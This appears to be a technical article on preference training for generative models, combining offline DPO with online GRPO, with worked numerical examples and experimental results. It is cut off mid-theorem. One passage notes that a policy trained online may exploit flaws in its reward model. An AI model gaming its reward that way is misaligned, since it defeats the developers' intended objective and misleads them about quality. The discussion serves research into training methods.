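# Offline preference optimisation and online group-based reinforcement learning in one training loop

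## Preference data and two ways of training on it

A generative model produces text, images or video in response to a prompt. Its developers first train it to imitate a very large collection of existing material, then train it further on judgements about which of its outputs people prefer. This second stage takes two main forms. Offline training uses a dataset of judgements completed before the run begins. During online training, the model generates new outputs and a reward function scores them.

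Developers of image models now commonly use both offline and online methods. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang et al., 2026) compared ten technical reports from leading image-generation teams, released between April 2025 and April 2026. It found a near-consensus on combining offline Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) with online Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), although the teams' variants of GRPO differ widely.

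Hands are a good example of what this training is for. *HandEval* (2025), a paper on scoring generated hands, lists extra fingers, missing fingers and distorted anatomy as frequent faults even in the well-known image generators Stable Diffusion, DALL·E and Midjourney. Seven months later, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, still found such errors in the widely used models FLUX and SDXL. Given the prompt "a woman waving at the camera", a hypothetical model might draw a normal hand in 40 images out of 100 and a malformed one in the other 60. Its developers want more normal hands without spoiling faces, lighting or anything else the model already does well.

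### The model as a policy

Preference training uses terms from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in a given situation. Here the situation is the prompt, $x$, the action is the output, $y$, and the policy is the model itself, $\pi(y \mid x)$. The hypothetical model's policy assigns a total probability of 0.4 to images with normal hands. Preference training changes the policy by moving probability from some outputs to others.

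A language model builds its output from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 therefore has probability 0.18.

Most image and video generators are diffusion or flow models, which generate by removing noise in steps. During training, the network receives a clean image mixed with random noise and learns to predict what would turn the mixture back towards the clean image. In rectified flow, a popular kind of flow model, the prediction target is the clean image minus the noise. Generation starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. A diffusion model samples each step at random around the network's prediction,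 so a complete denoising path has a probability equal to the product of the probabilities of its steps. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) describes denoising as a decision process. The state consists of the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward arrives only after the last step, when the image is finished.

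### Preference pairs and the scores behind them

A preference pair consists of two outputs for one prompt, with a mark on the one that a judge, either a person or another model, chose. Wu and colleagues point out that people often compare two images more reliably than they grade one on an absolute scale, and this is much of the format's appeal.

The weakness of a preference pair is that it doesn't record why the annotator chose one image over the other. If an annotator looks at two pictures of waving women and picks the left one, the reason may be a better hand, better light or a nicer coat. Li and colleagues built their dataset to remove this ambiguity. They started with synthetic images whose anatomy annotators had approved and made a damaged version of each, either by repainting a region with a deliberate error or by distorting the figure's skeleton and regenerating the image. Eleven annotators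 screened about 25,000 candidate pairs and kept just over 10,000. On SSIM, a similarity measure that reaches 1 for identical images, the two images in a pair score 0.98 outside the damaged region and 0.53 inside it.

To get from pairs to numbers, most methods use the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every output has a hidden score, the reward $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of a judge choosing $y_w$ over $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

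$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If a normal hand has a reward of 2.0 and a six-fingered one 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula predicts that judges choose the normal hand about 82% of the time. With equal rewards, it predicts 50%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by assuming that a judge perceives each reward plus a random error and picks the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, this gives exactly the same formula.

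Comparisons determine rewards only up to an added constant, so 12.0 and 10.5 would fit the same judgements as well as 2.0 and 0.5. This is harmless, but the model also requires consistent preferences across the whole pool of judges, which is more awkward because a pool can be inconsistent even when each judge is consistent. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which three judges rank three outputs, from best to worst, as C, A, B; B, C, A; and A, B, C. Two of the three judges then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no set of scores can reproduce these majority preferences. The problem is probably small for finger counts, on which nearly everyone agrees, and larger for composition or colour.

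A reward model is a network that estimates $r$ from such data. Its developers train it to make the recorded choices likely under Bradley–Terry, which means minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs. When the network gives the chosen image 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the loss for that pair is 0.20. With the two scores the wrong way round it is 1.70, and training pushes hard to correct them. The finished reward model can score images that no annotator has ever seen, which is what makes it practical to grade thousands of new images during a run.

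*InfinityHuman* (2025), a paper on generating video of people from audio, describes a reward model for the running example. The team manually assembled 10,000 paired images of hands, used them to tune an existing open-source preference scorer, and trained the video model to raise its hand score. Larger projects use several scorers together. The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes separate reward models for distortion, a recognisably AI-generated look, general human preference and the accuracy of text inside the picture.

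### Reward minus a penalty for drift

A reward model is only an estimate, and it is least trustworthy on images unlike those in its training data. A policy that chases the score without restraint may end up producing exactly such images. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training:

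$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero while the two policies agree and grows as they part. The constant $\beta$ sets its price. Zeng and colleagues give the exact solution, in which each output's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that rises with its reward:

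$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose that a normal hand has a reward of 1 and a malformed hand a reward of 0, and that the reference policy draws normal hands 40% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy draws them 83% of the time. A policy that drew only normal hands would have a higher expected reward, 1.00 instead of 0.83, but its KL divergence would be 0.92 instead of 0.39, and the total would fall from 0.63 to 0.54. Raising $\beta$ to 1 lowers the best policy's share of normal hands to 64%, and lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises it above 99.9%. Any output that has zero probability under the reference policy also has zero probability under the best policy, whatever its reward.

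Some teams leave the penalty out, including Gupta and colleagues in their work on diffusion models. They cite earlier experiments in which the penalty made no difference to final performance, and theoretical work suggesting that training on the model's own samples keeps the model near its starting point even without the penalty.

### When the data are made, and who made them

DPO and GRPO both aim to achieve high reward while limiting how far the policy drifts. DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or new samples. GRPO has the policy generate a group of outputs for each prompt, scores them, and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

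Writers often describe this contrast with two sets of terms as though they were synonyms. Offline and online concern when the data are made, before the run or during it. Off-policy and on-policy concern who made them: on-policy data come from the current policy, and off-policy data from anything else, including other models, human artists and older versions of the same model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, call the two distinctions related but not identical. All four combinations can occur:

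| | On-policy | Off-policy |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Developers sample 10,000 images from today's model, collect judgements on them, and then start training on the finished file | Developers train on a finished file of images from a different generator |
| Online | Each update uses images that the model generated a moment earlier | Updates also reuse images that the model generated several hundred updates earlier |

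Li and colleagues' experiment with SDXL belongs in the top right-hand cell, since a pipeline built on FLUX had made the preferred images.

The top left-hand cell shows that offline data can be on-policy, but this is only true at the start of training. At the first update, the data are on-policy because the images came from the model being updated. A thousand updates later, the model may rarely draw a sixth finger, while the dataset still contains the old model's six-fingered hands. An offline run that starts on-policy therefore drifts off-policy as training changes the model but not the dataset.

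An experiment with language models separates the terms more completely. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same loss, closely related to DPO's, for online and offline training, so that only the source of the samples differed. They saved everything that an online run had generated and trained a fresh copy of the starting model on it in the original order. This second run is offline because its dataset was complete before it began. Yet it starts from the same parameters and uses the same batches, so it repeats the online run's updates, apart from small numerical differences due to hardware. Each batch is therefore on-policy when the model trains on it. If the saved data is shuffled, the batches no longer match the model's current policy. Nobody would train a model this way in practice, because producing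 the data takes a full online run.

Papers define "online" and "offline" differently. *BPO* (2024) treats on-policy learning as a special case of online learning. Under that definition, a fixed file of fresh samples counts simply as offline data, and the category in the table's top left-hand cell does not exist. The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the field has no unified definition of the two terms, and bases its own distinction on whether feedback arrives in real time. It also reports that some researchers call training against a frozen reward model "offline", even when every output is new. A result about "online" training may therefore concern fresh outputs, fresh judgements or both.

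### The argument for combining the methods

Gupta and colleagues describe offline preference methods and online reinforcement learning as complementary, and suggest hybrids of the two as future work. The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* gives a practical reason for using both. Because offline learning scales efficiently, the team ran DPO at relatively large scale and reserved on-policy methods for a small, fine-grained refinement. Tang and colleagues add that an offline algorithm whose dataset keeps receiving new data is effectively an online one, which suggests that developers could alternate the methods indefinitely. Put together, the case for a single training loop rests on five premises:

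1. Offline updates are stable and cheap. The developers pay for the images and judgements once, can inspect them before training, and need not generate anything during the run.
2. The dataset's coverage, meaning how well its outputs represent those that a good policy would produce, limits the result. If the file contains no hands holding chopsticks, offline training has little to teach the model about them.
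3. On-policy sampling gets past this limit. The model tries many versions of the chopsticks prompt, a reward function scores them, and the occasional correct grip is reinforced even though no such image was in the file.
4. What the model finds in this way can become new preference data. Reviewers can pair the correct grip with a failed attempt at the same prompt and add the pair to the dataset.
5. Repeating the cycle keeps improving the model. The next offline update starts from better data, the next round of sampling starts from a better policy, and each round has something left to find.

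The last two premises are that a team's discoveries make good training data and that further rounds keep bringing gains. A team needs them only if it plans a continuing cycle rather than one offline stage and one online stage.

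## How offline preference optimisation learns from a fixed dataset

The premise that offline updates are stable and need little compute rests mainly on DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It replaced a two-stage procedure in which developers trained a reward model on human comparisons and then used online reinforcement learning to raise the policy's score from that model.

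### From the penalised objective to a loss

The derivation begins with the exact solution of the penalised objective, this time with its normalising constant $Z(x)$ written out:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other policy does better, substitute the solution back into the objective, which then splits into two parts:

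$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*}\big)$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^{*}$. In the earlier example of the waving hands, with $\beta = 0.5$, $Z$ is $0.4e^{2} + 0.6 \approx 3.56$, so $\beta \log Z$ is about 0.63, the total that the best policy reached in that example.

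The formula is of little direct use, because computing $Z(x)$ would mean adding up a term for every image the model could possibly draw. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Every policy therefore implies a reward, the one for which that policy would be the best. $Z(x)$ is still unknown, but it depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. In the hands example, the log-ratio term is 0.37 for a normal hand and −0.63 for a malformed one. The difference is exactly 1, the same as between the original rewards of 1 and 0.

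What remains contains nothing that a computer cannot calculate, at least for a language model. The last step is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^{*}$. Without the part that cancels, its implied reward is $\hat r(y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, and training makes the recorded choices as likely as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

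This is the loss for training a reward model, with a scaled log-ratio in place of the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the substitution loses nothing essential. Two rewards that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy. Under mild assumptions, every family of such equivalent rewards includes one with the log-ratio form.

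In the standard recipe, the reference policy generates both outputs of each pair. When the pairs come from another model, Rafailov and colleagues first train the reference policy to imitate the chosen outputs, which makes its outputs more like those in the dataset.

### One update in numbers

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

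Training moves the parameters against this gradient. The difference in the last bracket directs the update towards a higher log-probability for the chosen output and a lower one for the rejected output. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ is a weight between 0 and 1, and it is largest for pairs in which the rejected output has the higher implied reward. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight a language model can degenerate.

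Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that, partway through training, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen output and −1 for the rejected one. The policy then produces the chosen output about 7.4 times as often as the reference policy does, and the rejected one about 0.37 times as often. The implied rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, which gives a scaled margin of 0.3:

$$-\log \sigma(0.3) \approx 0.554, \qquad \sigma(-0.3) \approx 0.426$$

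At the start of training, when the two policies are identical, the loss is 0.693 and the gradient weight is 0.5. Swapping the two log-ratios would give a loss of 0.854 and a gradient weight of 0.574. If the two log-probabilities could move independently, a step of size 1 would raise the chosen response's log-probability by $0.1 \times 0.426 \approx 0.043$, lower the rejected response's by the same amount, and reduce the loss to 0.551.

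The constant $\beta$ determines how far apart a pair's log-ratios must move before the pair has little effect on training. The pair's weight falls to 0.05 at a difference of about 29 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and about 6 when it is 0.5.

Two features of this calculation cause problems later. In a real network, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected outputs can't move independently, because the same parameters produce both. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. A log-ratio of −4 for the chosen output and −7 for the rejected one gives the same margin, loss and weight as +2 and −1, even though at −4 the policy produces the chosen output at less than 2% of the reference policy's rate.

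### Denoising errors in place of probabilities

For diffusion models, the probabilities in the loss can't be computed directly, because an image's probability is the sum over all the denoising paths that could produce it, and there are too many to add up. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) points out that a naive application of DPO would have to treat each output as an entire path from pure noise to finished image. A preference dataset doesn't include these paths, only the finished images.

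Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this problem by replacing the unknown denoising path with the noising process from ordinary training, which is known exactly. *Linear-DPO* (2026) sets out the steps for both diffusion and flow models. Jensen's inequality, a rule about averages of curved functions, allows the average over noise levels to move outside the log-sigmoid. Training then minimises an upper bound on the loss instead of the loss itself, but each update needs only one randomly chosen noise level. At that level, the method compares bell curves of equal width, whose KL divergence is proportional to the squared distance between their centres, so every log-probability becomes a squared prediction error.

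Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, write the result in terms of the noise $\epsilon$ that went into the mixture $x_t$ and the noise that each network predicts:

$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t) - \epsilon\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t) - \epsilon\|^2, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(-\beta(\ell_w - \ell_l)\big)$$

A negative $\ell$ means that the policy denoises the image better than the reference policy does, which serves as a proxy for giving the image a higher probability. Suppose the reference policy's halved squared errors are 0.120 on a normal hand and 0.140 on a six-fingered one, and the policy's are 0.118 and 0.141. Then $\ell_w - \ell_l$ is −0.003. Such small differences need a large $\beta$. *Reg-DPO* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2025) uses 500 for video, which would make the scaled margin 1.5 and the loss 0.20. Values of $\beta$ are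 not directly comparable between papers, because some formulas, such as the one in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), also multiply $\beta$ by the number of denoising steps.

### What is stable and cheap about it

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) says online reinforcement learning is expensive and unstable because it needs fresh samples from the current model at every update. It also notes that the method must keep several large models in memory and that the policy may exploit flaws in the reward model. DPO needs neither the sampling nor a separate reward model. Because the dataset is fixed, a team can train on it twice with different settings and know that the data did not cause any difference in the results. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes DPO as simpler to implement and more stable to train.

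In early experiments with language models of up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO) matched or beat PPO, an established online algorithm, at controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue. For images, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) reports running Diffusion-DPO for 4,000 iterations on a two-billion-parameter model and 2,000 on an eight-billion-parameter model. The tuned models produced more attractive images with better-spelled text, and human raters confirmed the improvement on a set of 128 prompts.

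Offline preference optimisation can still require a lot of memory and labelling time for video. Du and colleagues worked with a 14-billion-parameter model, and DPO requires a frozen reference policy of the same size alongside it. They estimated that the models and the optimiser's working values took up around 130 GB of GPU memory, before counting the videos. Annotators needed about ten days to label 9,788 pairs of generated clips, and only 1,068 of those pairs combined a good chosen video with a clear difference in quality.

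DPO also restrains drift less than its derivation suggests. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training. The loss on a pair falls from 0.31 at a scaled margin of 1 to 0.05 at a margin of 3, but it never reaches zero. If every judge would make the same choice, training can therefore keep widening the margin indefinitely. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a variant they describe, minimises the squared distance between the scaled margin and 1, which pulls the policy back if it overshoots.

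### Chosen outputs that become less likely

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a run in which the average log-probability of the chosen outputs falls along with the loss. Others had noticed this and blamed limited model capacity, long answers or large datasets, but Razin and colleagues produced it with a single prompt and single-token answers.

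Preference training can make the preferred answer less likely, an effect called displacement. When the language model OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 during training, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. Displacement can also be harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", nearly all of the probability of "Yes" moved to other spellings of the same word.

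DPO can make the chosen token less likely because of how a language model scores tokens. The model takes the dot product of an internal vector, computed from the text so far, and a learned vector for each token. A DPO update shifts the internal vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If those two token vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remainder may have little to do with the chosen token. In a made-up example, the token vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (1, 1) for "Never" and (−1, −1) for "Yes". If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the update direction is (0, −1). A unit step in that direction lowers the score of "Never" by 1, leaves the score of "No" unchanged and raises the score of "Yes" by 1. If "Yes" was already more likely than "Never", "No" loses probability.

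For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how similar a pair looks to the model, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. With $H_w$ and $H_l$ for the sums of the internal vectors over the chosen and the rejected answer,

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

Models were trained on subsets of 512 preference pairs, with scores that differed between subsets. The chosen answers lost more probability in subsets with higher scores and gained some in those with the lowest scores. The number of characters that differed between the two answers in a pair did not predict these changes.

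Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests more reliably, but both models refused less often afterwards. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Each model had generated its own training answers, so starting with on-policy data did not prevent the drop. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, and training the model to prefer one refusal over another moved probability towards compliance. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. Adding an imitation loss on the chosen answers also prevented it, but filtering raised the refusal rate more.

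In text, near-identical pairs are the most prone to displacement. The paired images in Li and colleagues' hand dataset are nearly identical outside the damaged region. It is unclear whether such image pairs are also prone to displacement, since the CHES score applies only to language models.

### Images and the rejected half of the pair

Image models show a similar fault. When Fu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO, the model's denoising errors rose on both chosen and rejected images. They rose faster on the rejected images, so the gap between the two widened as intended. With prolonged training, oversaturated colours and texture artefacts appeared, and automatic preference scores levelled off or declined after an early rise.

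Their remedy limits the influence of the rejected image. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two errors, and $\lambda$ the weight on the rejected image's gradient. A small step of size $\eta$ changes the chosen image's error by approximately

$$-\eta\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \lambda\, g_w \cdot g_l\big)$$

If $g_w \cdot g_l$ is positive, making the rejected image worse also makes the chosen one worse, and the error on the chosen image rises once $\lambda$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2 / (g_w \cdot g_l)$. For example, if $\|g_w\|^2$ is 1 and $g_w \cdot g_l$ is 2, the limit is 0.5. Fu and colleagues multiply this limit by a safety factor, 0.4 for SDXL, and never let $\lambda$ exceed 1. To save computation, they take the gradients with respect to the network's output rather than its parameters, which adds about half a per cent to the time of a training step.

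The results on HPS v2, an automatic score of human preference, come with a surprise:

| Training | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| None on preferences | 0.2697 | 0.2900 |
| Imitation of chosen images only | 0.2838 | 0.2883 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2743 | 0.2927 |
| Diffusion-DPO with limited rejected gradient | 0.2827 | 0.2938 |

Diffusion-DPO improved on the original model in both cases, so rising errors do not immediately spoil the images. Limiting the rejected gradient improved the results further. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, however, training only to imitate the chosen images worked best, while on SDXL it made the results worse. This is probably because the chosen images were better than what Stable Diffusion 1.5 usually generates but no better than what SDXL generates.

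### Adding imitation to the loss

Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO) includes imitation in its loss. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* for models that answer questions about images. After large-scale training with DPO alone, such models sometimes gave repetitive answers and failed to produce sensible reasoning. The MPO loss is a weighted sum of a preference loss $\mathcal{L}_p$, a quality loss $\mathcal{L}_q$ and a generation loss $\mathcal{L}_g$.

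The preference loss is DPO's. The quality loss judges each answer separately, by comparing its implied reward with a moving average $\delta$ of earlier rewards:

$$\mathcal{L}_q = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \delta\big) - \log \sigma\big(\delta - \hat r(y_l)\big)$$

The generation loss is ordinary imitation of the chosen answer, averaged over its tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_g = -\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

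With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the earlier log-ratios of +2 and −1 give a quality loss of 1.24. Log-ratios of −4 and −7 give the same DPO loss as that pair, but a higher quality loss of 1.33. The quality loss only partly protects against both log-ratios falling, because $\delta$ also falls if both rewards fall slowly. The generation loss has no moving reference like $\delta$. It is 0.57 for a three-token answer with a probability of 0.18, and any fall in that probability raises it.

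Wang and colleagues tested the mixture on InternVL2-8B, using about three million automatically built pairs. On M3CoT, a test of reasoning about images, the model's accuracy with step-by-step answers rose from 57.0% to 79.2%. Training it only to imitate the chosen answers raised accuracy to 67.8%, so the rejected answers clearly helped in this case. In a comparison of loss functions, DPO and its variants did little to improve step-by-step reasoning without an added imitation loss. A version that updated the reference policy every few steps did much worse on step-by-step answers than on direct ones, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the reference should stay frozen. *Skywork R1V2* (2025) used the same three-part loss to prepare a model for reinforcement learning.

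Du and colleagues took a similar approach for video. When they trained the 14-billion-parameter model Wan2.1 with plain DPO, the errors on chosen and rejected videos rose sharply together, the gradient weight shrank towards zero, and grid-like blurring spread across the output. They explain this geometrically. In a high-dimensional space, almost every point lies far from any given target, so an unconstrained prediction will probably move away from the target. This argument treats an update as a random jump, but gradient descent does not move at random, so the measured errors are better evidence than the argument.

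Reg-DPO adds the policy's squared error on the chosen video, multiplied by a constant $r$, to the DPO loss. With $r = 25$, training remained unstable and quality kept declining. At 50 it fluctuated, and from 125 upwards the curves were smooth and quality improved during training. By default, $r$ equals DPO's current gradient weight (including the factor $\beta$), which gives the chosen video twice the weight of the rejected one.

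They also changed the data, using real videos as the chosen outputs and having five generators produce the rejected ones from the same first frame and description, instead of asking annotators to compare generated clips. In a test with plain DPO, they trained one model on 4,932 of these pairs and another on the same number of annotated pairs. Raters preferred the picture quality of the model trained on real-video pairs on 217 test prompts and that of the other model on 95, with 183 ties. Combining the two datasets gave worse results than using the real-video pairs alone. Real videos differ plainly from generated ones, so this approach fits Razin and colleagues' advice to train on clearly distinct pairs, although every chosen video is off-policy.

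Raters compared Reg-DPO with the alternatives on about 500 prompts per task. The chosen outputs were real videos throughout. Each cell shows how often raters preferred Reg-DPO's picture quality and how often they preferred the other model's; the rest were ties.

| Task | Against the original model | Against imitation only | Against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity, from a first frame | 62% to 22% | 52% to 29% | 53% to 26% |
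| Varied subjects, from a first frame | 48% to 20% | 41% to 25% | 34% to 20% |
| Varied subjects, from text alone | 59% to 22% | 45% to 24% | 34% to 25% |

Reg-DPO has a moderate advantage over plain DPO, though automatic measurements show it less clearly. Du and colleagues also report totals from the benchmark VBench, but these add up ranks, which makes tiny differences look large. The raw scores do show a drawback of imitation. In videos of varied subjects generated from a first frame, imitation alone cut measured motion from 0.68 to 0.59, while Reg-DPO kept it at 0.67. In videos generated from text alone, plain DPO raised motion from 0.34 to 0.50, and Reg-DPO raised it only to 0.41.

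Much of the stability in these experiments also came from training only a small part of the model. Du and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices. When they updated all parameters, the model often collapsed and produced flicker, grids or solid blue frames. The successful DPO runs in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* also used LoRA.

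The DPO loss does not reveal any of these failures. In Du and colleagues' runs, it fell fastest just as the model was moving away from both kinds of video. They tracked the two errors separately, and every 300 steps they saved the model, generated test videos and scored them. Although offline training needs no new samples for its updates, a team still has to generate some to find out when to stop.

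## Coverage, and how far it limits offline training

The DPO loss is computed only on the outputs in the dataset. The model can produce many others, and training changes their probabilities only as a side effect. The second premise of the case for a combined loop is that this limits what offline training can achieve. Part of that premise has been proved, but the theorem is narrower than the premise suggests.

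### Coverage as a ratio of probabilities

Let $\mu(y \mid x)$ and $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probabilities that the data source and the policy, respectively, produce output $y$ for prompt $x$. The data cover the policy well if no output is much more likely under the policy than under the source. Coverage is measured by the largest ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$ over all prompts and outputs. A value of 10 means that, for some prompt, the policy is ten times as likely as the source to produce some output. The ratio is infinite if the policy can produce an output that the source never does.

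Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compare two conditions on this ratio. Global coverage sets a limit for every possible policy, while local coverage sets one only for policies within a KL divergence $\kappa$ of the reference policy:

$$\text{global:}\ \ \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}\ \text{ for every } \pi, \qquad \text{local:}\ \ \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \le C_{\kappa}\ \text{ if } \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \kappa$$

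For each output, "every possible policy" includes one that produces it with probability 1. Global coverage therefore requires every output to have a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$ in the data.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible outputs, A, B and C, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the reference policy also generated the data, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is 10, because a policy could produce C every time. If the KL divergence from the reference policy is limited to 0.1, no policy can give C a probability above about 26%, so $C_{\kappa}$ is about 2.6. If the limit is 2.3 or higher, it excludes no policy and the two constants are equal.

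Real models are far from global coverage in any useful sense. If the reference policy gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.5, the answer's probability is about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least $10^{30}$.

### What the comparisons leave open

Suppose that judges compare A with B many times and choose A in 75% of cases, but that no pair contains C. Under Bradley–Terry, a 75% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. With $\beta = 1$, DPO reaches its lowest loss when

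$$\log \frac{\pi(A)}{0.5} - \log \frac{\pi(B)}{0.4} = \log 3, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = 3 \times \frac{0.5}{0.4} = 3.75$$

The data determine nothing else. C can have almost any probability, provided that A and B share the rest in the ratio 3.75 to 1. The two policies P and Q below fit equally well:

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
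| Reference | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0 |
| P | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.562 | 0.13 |
| Q | 0.075 | 0.02 | 0.905 | 0.562 | 1.79 |

P's implied rewards make C exactly as good as B. Q's implied rewards put C 4.1 points above A, which would mean that judges choose C over A 98% of the time. If C is actually only as good as B, and B has a reward of 0, P is the best possible policy and scores 0.69 on the penalised objective, while Q scores −1.71. More comparisons of A with B would never distinguish P from Q.

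A reward model trained on the same file has no evidence about C either. But online training samples from the policy, so C sometimes appears, receives a score and counts towards the KL penalty. For online training to end at Q, the reward model would have to score C at 5.2, against 1.1 for A and 0 for B. Capping all scores at 2 limits the effect of overestimating C. In the worst case, the policy still produces C too often, with probabilities of 0.57 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.28 for C, and the objective is 0.41.

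### The separation theorem

Song and colleagues proved a general version of this contrast. They assume the following:

- Judges follow Bradley–Terry, and the true reward has an upper and a lower limit.
- The reference policy generated the outputs in the data, so $\mu = \pi_{\text{ref}}$.
- The learned reward is accurate on such outputs, with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$. For DPO, the learned reward is the implied one.
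- In online training, the reward model's scores always lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, and the optimiser finds the best policy for those scores.

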